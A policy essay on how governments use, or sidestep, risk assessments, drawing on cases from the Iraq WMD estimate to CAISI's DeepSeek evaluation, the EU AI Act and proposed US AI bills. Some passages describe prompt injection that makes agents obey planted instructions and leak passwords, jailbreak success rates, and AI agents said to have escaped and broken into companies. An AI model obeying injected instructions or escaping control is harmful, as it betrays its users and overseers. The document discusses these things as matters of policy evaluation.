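The WMD Commission, which Bush created in 2004 to examine weapons intelligence, blamed the agencies. Its *Case Study* lists the estimate's main claims about Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical programmes and concludes that they "were all wrong". Almost all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the agencies' judgements. If they were right, leaders and legislators relied on bad advice that the agencies had given in good faith. However, the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used that advice.

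The Carnegie Endowment (2006) quotes Paul Pillar, who coordinated American intelligence on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, as saying that the administration used intelligence "not to inform decision-making" but to justify what it had already decided. Before the estimate was finished, Vice President Dick Cheney had already stated that Iraq possessed chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The administration also never asked for the estimate, which suggests it did not need one to decide.

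The Senate committee's 2004 inquiry found no attempt by officials to make analysts change their judgements about weapons, but three of the committee's Democratic members disagreed. Prados describes repeated questioning by Cheney, who visited the CIA almost a dozen times. Pillar thought that politicisation was usually subtle and that any analyst would be reluctant to admit to it. The analysts' denials may still be true, but this reluctance makes them weaker evidence than they seem.

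The two accounts are partly about different people. The estimate can't have persuaded the administration to adopt a position it was already defending in the summer, but it could have misled members of Congress, who had asked for it to help them decide how to vote. If the estimate had plainly stated how thin the evidence was, the administration would probably have pressed on, but some votes might have changed.

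Jackson doubts that reading the full text would have changed many votes. Even the State Department's analysts, who disputed the main nuclear claim, saw signs of a limited Iraqi effort. Graham was unusual in drawing a different conclusion from the details.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives the main results. Context slightly changes how most of them should be interpreted.

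| Result | Context |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, was not in the test |
| One American model cost 35% less for similar performance | This was GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5 |
| AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker | The comparison was with GPT-5 and Opus 4. The open American model, gpt-oss, did at least as well as DeepSeek's models |
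| With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | The jailbreak was already well known |
| DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | The rates were about 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models |

The percentages in the last row come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. They show why a ratio alone can mislead. In English, about 19 answers in 20 contained none of the narratives, though "four times as many" sounds like a model that constantly produces propaganda.

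The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as a victory, saying in the announcement that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that he repeated much of this on social media the next day. But the centre's testers called their work preliminary, acknowledged limits in their methods and did not claim that any model was superior overall, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

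The case therefore shows two signs of justification. First, the administration took its position before the evaluation, since President Trump had told the centre in his July 2025 AI plan to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign influence in them. Second, Lutnick left out the testers' doubts. Others used the results in a similar way. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". There is no clear public evidence that the evaluation changed a specific decision.

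The evaluation may also have helped the centre claim authority. The centre was insecure in Boswell's sense, since the department had changed the centre's name and remit only that June and no law required anyone to heed it. A well-publicised test of a Chinese rival was a good way to show its new leaders what it could do. Senator Budd (2026) cited the evaluation when he argued in a June 2026 letter that America's ability to evaluate advanced AI would become more important. This was a reasonable use of the evaluation, because a competent test is evidence that the government can evaluate such systems.

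### Does the motive matter?

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a "hit piece". Hartford builds AI models without the usual safeguards and strongly supports open models, so he has an interest in the argument. He objected that anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without sending data to China, that some of the benchmarks were private, and that the testers had not tested American models for American bias. He also said they had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but they had included gpt-oss, which is open.

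The best reply is that the quality of the measurements depends on the methods used, not on what Lutnick hoped to gain. Suppose a hospital runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers to handle email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions, and the model could obey them and pass on staff passwords, even though no data goes to DeepSeek. The centre's simulations tested this sort of attack, and Hartford's point about running the model locally doesn't address it.

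Motive can still affect which measurements people see. The headline comparison used GPT-5 and Opus 4, which made the gap in hijacking look larger than a comparison with gpt-oss would have. Private benchmarks prevent companies from training their models on the answers, but outsiders can't check the results.

The centre's later work is better evidence of its independence than anything in the first evaluation, because it includes findings that would not help a politician argue that Chinese AI is always expensive and insecure. In 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but found it more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In another assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

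Some suspicion of the centre remained. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre "likely has its own political agenda", because the centre had reported a widening gap between American and Chinese models while an independent index showed a fairly constant one. The two used different tests, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove bias.

### Australia's guardrails

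Australia's Labor government began consulting the public on AI in 2023. In early 2024 it set up a temporary group of experts to advise on compulsory rules, or "guardrails", for AI in high-risk settings. In September 2024 the government published a paper proposing ten guardrails for developers and the organisations that use their systems. The rules covered testing, transparency and accountability, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

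Fifteen months later the government dropped the idea. Its National AI Plan of December 2, 2025, relied on existing laws instead, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the plan also assigned a new AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI.

This could be a case of delay by consultation. For more than two years, ministers could answer demands for regulation by pointing to work in progress. The process ended without compulsory rules, which was about the best result possible for companies that disliked the guardrails.

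But a government that only wanted to gain time would have been unwise to publish ten specific rules that critics could quote later. It is at least as likely that the government changed its mind. A new minister took over the industry portfolio after the May 2025 election, and in August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing law for gaps. Outside the government, critics thought existing laws were inadequate while supporters welcomed the focus on innovation, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

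The consultation therefore delayed regulation, but the public record doesn't show that ministers intended it to. An evaluator would look in cabinet papers for advice to keep consulting until after the election, or for evidence that ministers had decided against the guardrails before they read the responses.

### When symbolic use does some good

Symbolic use is so common that condemning all of it would mean condemning almost all governments. The National Research Council quotes the political scientist William Gormley's judgement that when officials use scientific information at all, they more often use it to reinforce an opinion than to change one. But evidence that opponents find hard to ignore can also be hard for the government to disregard.

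Australia's proposed AI guardrails are an example. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) could call the government's decision to abandon them "a major reversal" because ministers had published specific proposals, not just a promise to think about AI safety. The criticism didn't bring the guardrails back, but it made the government defend its choice.

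The Iraq estimate made it much easier for the Senate committee to compare officials' speeches with what the agencies had told those officials. The committee published the comparison in 2008, five years after the invasion. Such a document can help establish who was responsible, but it protects people only if somebody checks the claims before the decision, and few senators did so in this case.

Political cover can also be useful. California's expert report may have provided it for a governor who had vetoed one AI bill and then signed another. Delay is sensible when a test could change the decision and waiting does little harm, even if a minister orders the test for cynical reasons.

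Symbolic use of an assessment does the most harm when it hides how weak the evidence is, or persuades people that a danger is being dealt with when it isn't. It can also hurt the testers by making their work easier to dismiss. Lutnick's triumphant tone gave Hartford an easy reason to reject the whole evaluation, including the hijacking result, which mattered to people running the models themselves. An institute can limit this damage by publishing its findings in its own words before a minister describes them, and by stating the main doubts in the first paragraph.

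### Several uses at once

Amara and colleagues' survey of Canadian officials found all three kinds of use together, which suggests that researchers who find symbolic use should still check whether a report had other effects. For example, the administration used the Iraq estimate to support a campaign already under way, while Graham used it to decide his vote.

The survey can't show that the same report is commonly used in all three ways. Officials answered questions about university research in general, so an official might have acted on one study and cited another only for show. Officials may also be reluctant to admit that they quoted something they hadn't read.

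The migration network Boswell studied is more direct evidence, though only one case. The staff who ran it insisted that it informed policy. Their senior managers were more interested in its power to win over national governments, and most of the people drafting the policies got their information elsewhere. An evaluator who interviewed only one of these groups would have gotten a clear answer about the network's purpose, but that answer would have depended on the group.

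## Duties to respond, agreed thresholds and follow-up

Ministers can usually welcome an assessment and then not act on it without breaking any rule. Parliaments and auditors have tried to change this by attaching obligations to findings, ranging from a duty to publish them to laws that the findings trigger. Fairly good evidence shows that governments carry out most ordinary recommendations when somebody keeps asking about them. We have very little evidence about AI, partly because few of the stronger obligations cover it yet.

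### Six ways to bind a decision to a finding

The table runs roughly from the weakest obligation to the strongest.

| Obligation | In the invented hospital case | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The ministry has to publish the nine-hour finding | Publish it late, or without the awkward parts |
| Duty to reply | The ministry has to say within two months whether it accepts a three-day limit | Reply late, or say the matter is "under review" |
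| Named owner and deadline | One official has to get every hospital to comply by June | Leave the post empty, or keep changing who holds it |
| Public tracking | A web page shows how many hospitals comply | Mark the work as complete too early |
| Threshold agreed in advance | If an AI attack takes less than six hours, the limit falls to one day | Change the test, or move the threshold |
| Legal power triggered by a finding | A law lets a regulator disconnect unsafe systems once testers show that the attack works | Avoid getting the finding, or decline to use the power |

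The order is only approximate, because a published finding that makes the front pages can have more effect than a legal power a regulator is afraid to use. The obligations also depend on each other, since nobody outside government can track a recommendation it never published.

### Publishing and replying

Publishing an assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act, but it lets people outside a ministry ask why nothing has happened. Governments can weaken this pressure by publishing late. British officials finished their report on Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic, in July 2017. The government published it in October 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic and after the Guardian had obtained a copy.

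A duty to reply goes further, because somebody in the department has to read the report and a minister has to approve an answer. The British government normally has two months to answer a parliamentary committee, so its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report on AI was due in mid-November 2026.

The simplest way to evade this duty is to respond late. In 1978 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, said that ministers would answer committee reports within six months, and the next government shortened the period. Brennan's *Analysing government responses to committee reports* found the Australian government "performing very poorly" at replying on time. It also found that the government accepted fewer recommendations from House of Representatives committees than the New South Wales government accepted from its own parliament's committees. Brennan took both results as signs that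 the Australian government did not consider House committees important to policymaking.

The government can also reply promptly without committing to anything. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the AI minister about regulation. The minister replied within a week that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). It would be unfair to expect much detail in a reply to a letter, but a formal response to a report can use the same phrase. A stricter duty would require the minister to accept, reject or defer each recommendation, and to give a date for anything deferred.

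Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, writes that American agencies sometimes agree with a recommendation on paper but have no plan to carry it out. Kshemendra Paul worked in an agency's inspector general's office and has also been on the receiving end of audits. In his account, agencies disagree more often than their formal replies suggest, because rejecting a recommendation starts an argument and agreeing without acting often doesn't.

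### What British committees achieve

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell (2013), in *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, tracked what happened to committee recommendations after the government replied. They followed a sample of more than a thousand recommendations that seven House of Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010, and interviewed people from the committees and the government. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations, at least in part, and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant policy changes also succeeded.

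The acceptance and implementation rates are similar, but the government may still have broken some of its promises. If it accepts 40 of 100 recommendations, carries out 25 of those and later adopts 15 that it had rejected, both rates are 40%, even though it dropped 15 recommendations it had accepted. Both rates also include recommendations for things that departments would have done anyway.

Counting recommendations misses some of what committees achieve. Officials told Benton and Russell that they prepared policies more carefully because they expected a committee to question them. An AI ministry may likewise respond better to a test if it knows it will have to explain its response publicly.

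The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether the government spends money well, appears far more successful. Departments accept nearly 90% of its recommendations, according to a London School of Economics blog article. This is probably partly because the committee avoids questioning a policy's aims, and a department can more easily agree to run a programme better than to drop it.

The committee's members still doubted that departments were carrying out the recommendations they had accepted. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion from the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, calling on ministers to explain to the House any accepted recommendation that they had not implemented within a year. Since 2012 the government has published regular progress reports. *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023) traced all 615 of the committee's recommendations from 2010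 to 2012 through the first 14 of these reports, to see how well the reports informed Parliament about what the government had done. Because the government writes the reports itself, someone else has to check whether the recommendations it lists as implemented really have been.

### Exercise Cygnus

A recommendation can go unimplemented even when a committee is responsible for it. In October 2016, more than 900 people from government, the health service and local emergency services spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope with such a pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, including some about how social care would manage when hospitals were full.

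The government responded by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the health department, to carry out the work. But when ministers began preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, they moved staff to that task and much of the board's work stopped. No more than eight of the 22 lessons were complete when Covid-19 arrived. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this failure to follow through.

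The finished work was useful. Emergency legislation that officials drafted after the exercise became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Acting on the other lessons would have helped less than it might seem, because the exercise concerned flu, and the inquiry also criticised the government for preparing for the wrong pandemic.

The inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out who will do what. For Cygnus, such a plan would have let outsiders see which tasks had stopped and who had stopped them, though it could not have supplied the missing staff.

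A named owner also has to be able to act. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would be an obvious owner for many findings about AI and hacking. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reports that Andersen had led CISA as acting director since February, that the president's nominee withdrew in April, and that no replacement had appeared by November. Andersen has won praise from both parties and has been making long-term plans, but a former official told Starks that a Senate-confirmed director can compete better for the agency's priorities inside the government.

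### What persistent auditors achieve

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has one of the most thorough follow-up systems. Its staff check each open recommendation at least once a year and post its status in a public database. The law requires agencies to tell Congress in writing what they have done. If an important recommendation stays open, GAO writes to the head of the department. It sent 31 such letters in the 2025 fiscal year, and for the first time also wrote to some agencies' finance and technology chiefs.

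According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, by fiscal year 2024 agencies had implemented 70% of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, down from between 75% and 77% in the previous four years. GAO then changed the measure to allow five years, because it thought agencies needed longer to solve increasingly complex problems, and reported a rate of 77% for 2025, against a target of 80%.

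The rise from 70% to 77% reflects the switch from a four-year to a five-year count, not a recovery. If GAO counted back five years in the same way as it had counted four, both figures describe the recommendations it made in fiscal year 2020. The share left undone then fell from 30% to 23% in the extra year, which means agencies completed about a quarter of the remaining recommendations. This is a good reason to keep following up. It also shows how an organisation can get closer to its target by redefining it, although GAO was open about the change. GAO (2026), a summary of its work in the following fiscal year, reports 1,296 improvements in government operations but no implementation rate.

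Follow-up works less well when Congress loses interest. GAO's senior staff testified at 46 hearings in 2025, about half the target, partly because committees held fewer hearings. Paul lists attention from Congress and from an agency's own leaders among the strongest reasons for the agency to act. He adds that recommendations are hard to close when they are vague or cover several problems at once.

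### Why these rates may not apply to AI

A 70% rate would be excellent for AI risk assessments, but there are reasons to expect less. GAO spent 96% of its audit resources in 2025 on work that Congress had requested or required, so nearly all of its audits had a sponsor. Its recommendations, such as improving a check for fraud, usually go to an agency that can carry them out. But a tester who finds that a model is dangerous may need a company to delay a product, or a legislature to create a power that no official has.

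A bigger difficulty is that AI findings quickly become outdated. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, only four years before December 2026. Tracking therefore makes more sense for lasting changes, such as faster patching or a plan for escaped AI agents, than for decisions about a single release.

AI testers also often publish a measurement without recommending anything. The public can't track whether anyone acted on a result such as "this model succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts" unless someone has first said what the government should do about it.

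### Agreeing the threshold first

A threshold agreed in advance fills that gap. Officials write down which result would lead to which step before the test, when they don't yet know which company will suffer. Abandoning that promise is embarrassing once the result is public.

The details matter a great deal. Suppose a government says that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes a practice attack in at least half of the attempts. A model whose true success rate is 60% should cross that threshold, but with only ten attempts it has about a 17% chance of falling short by luck. If the developer can submit the model three times and use the best result, the chance of escaping at least once is:

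1 − 0.834³ = 42%

With 100 attempts, the model would escape a single test only about 2% of the time. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts and count every test, not just the most favourable one.

Crossing a threshold also has to lead to action. The Federation of American Scientists explains that when a model crosses the threshold in President Trump's classified hacking tests, the government asks participating developers for early access to the model. This is only a request, so a company can refuse. Because the threshold is secret, officials could also raise it without outsiders noticing.

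Companies also set thresholds, but even a rating that sounds like a reason to stop can allow a release, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

### Laws that depend on a finding

A law can remove some of this discretion by requiring officials to act once they make a finding. American climate policy shows that such a law can be powerful, and that people will go to great lengths to avoid it.

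In April 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency then had to address whether they endangered the public. If it decided that they did, the law would require it to limit emissions from new cars. That December, the agency emailed the White House its conclusion that the gases were a danger. According to a New York Times report the following June, White House officials told the agency that they would not open the email.

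The agency formally made the finding in December 2009, under President Barack Obama, and issued limits for cars within months. The science had changed little in those two years. The legal trigger gave a scientific judgement unusual force, but the trigger worked only after an election brought in officials willing to receive that judgement.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act has a milder version of such a trigger. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

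After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But an alert is closer to a formal warning than to an automatic trigger for these strong powers, because the Act says only that the Commission "may" use them. The panel also has no laboratory comparable to AISI's, and depends largely on published work and on information that the Commission obtains for it.

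The panel does not appear to have issued any qualified alert publicly by early December 2026. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August, and the panel may have raised concerns in private, so the lack of a public alert is weak evidence that the system has failed. Still, the AI agents that escaped and broke into companies that summer seem an obvious subject for an alert. An early test of the system will be whether the Commission gives its reasons if it receives an alert and decides not to act.

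### What Britain lacks

Britain has one of the strongest government testing bodies but almost none of the stronger obligations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven of whose 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party, listed ten gaps in British policy in its report of November 18, 2026. Each of three gaps would be enough on its own to stop a test result from leading to a decision.

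- AISI has no statutory right to examine a model, and relies on voluntary access.
- The government has not defined which risks are unacceptable, so no result officially counts as a failure.
- Ministers have no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model that fails.

Closing only one of these gaps would achieve little. With a right of access but no threshold, AISI could measure a danger and ministers could argue indefinitely about whether it was too great. If there were a threshold but no power to halt a model, the government could announce that the model was too dangerous while the company went on selling it.

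The committee points out that nothing guarantees action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. If AISI had judged GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards inadequate, for example, the government could have done little more than ask OpenAI to wait.

Other gaps affect what testers would learn. Companies have no general duty to report incidents or to prove that a model is safe before they release it, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike a trigger, this duty would require developers to act on a danger without waiting for a government finding.

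A British power to halt deployment would have limits because most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which the committee accepts are outside Britain's legal reach. Ministers could perhaps keep a model out of British shops and offices, but they could not stop its development or recall copies people had already downloaded. This is one reason the committee wants an international convention as well as new laws.

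Andy Burnham's principles for AI resemble the committee's, but the committee's main domestic proposals still need an answer, which is due in January 2027 on the usual two-month timetable. The committee will have a chance to follow up, since it has said that this report is the first in a series. A reply that accepts the case for a power to halt deployment, and names the bill that will contain it, would be far better evidence of influence than a statement of shared principles.

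### Three proposals in the US Congress

American lawmakers have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article by Transformer, compares three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

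| Proposal | What could follow from a bad result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block the model | No binding federal safety standards to define a bad result |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator could refuse approval, and the developer could not release the model | Slow testing would also hold up safe models |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The government could block the model and require limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

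The biggest difference between a power to block and the MONITOR Act is what happens if officials do nothing. Under a power to block, the model goes on sale, whereas the MONITOR Act keeps an advanced model off the market until somebody approves it. An official who wanted to ignore an alarming result would have to sign an approval, which would leave a record of who made the decision.

The SAFE AI Act would make the finding more likely because it would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could notice a danger during development, when changing course is easier. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to other people from their models' unintended actions. That would give companies a reason to act on a bad result even if the regulator didn't, particularly if a court could later read the evaluators' warning. But most of the measures would not begin for 18 months,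 and if the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in that time.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to judgement. This could be an advantage in a field that changes quickly, but it would also give a company more room to argue that its result wasn't bad enough to justify a block. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

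### Can binding triggers backfire?

The strongest obligations could make assessments worse. If a "fail" would keep a valuable product off the market, testers will be under pressure to avoid giving one. They can do this without lying, by spending less time looking for a dangerous ability. British committees that review existing laws seem to respond to a similar incentive. Weaker recommendations are more likely to be accepted, and committees write some of them with that in mind.

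The best protection is to separate the measurement from the decision. Testers would report how often the model succeeded, how many attempts they made and how hard they tried, and someone else would compare the result with a threshold set in advance. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. These steps wouldn't remove the pressure completely, but requiring testers to record their hours would make a half-hearted search hard to hide.

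Sponsors may avoid a duty to respond by never ordering the test. A minister who knows that a finding would force an unpopular decision has a good reason to do this, and the unopened email shows that the worry is realistic. A law can reduce the problem by requiring a test of every new model above a certain size, so that no minister has to request it. It can also treat a missing result as a failed test, as approval systems in effect do.

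That solution needs enough testers. If a centre can test two models a month and companies submit three, twelve will be waiting after a year, and the newest will wait six months. Officials would then be tempted to approve models after a superficial check. The US Food and Drug Administration had long delays in reviewing drugs in the 1980s, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help it hire reviewers. Fees could also help pay for AI testers, although the testers would then depend partly on the companies they judge.

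A trigger can also remain in force after the science behind it is out of date. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. In 1977 regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because large amounts had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban that year, and researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not apply to humans. AI thresholds may become outdated much faster. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

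Lawmakers can guard against this by putting the test in a schedule that officials must regularly review, as with the number of days in the hospital rule. The EU partly does this, since the Commission can change its computing threshold without a new Act. If officials miss a test's review date, the trigger could stay in force briefly while testers replace the test. Otherwise officials could disable the trigger by neglecting the review.

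Governments should also be able to override a threshold when it produces a foolish result, because no one can foresee every case when writing one. In the hospital case, a new test might show that an attack takes five hours, which would automatically cut the time for installing fixes to one day. The health minister might know that one day is too short to check that a fix won't shut down a ventilator. The law could let the minister keep the three-day limit for those machines if the minister published the reasons within two weeks and the exception expired after three months.
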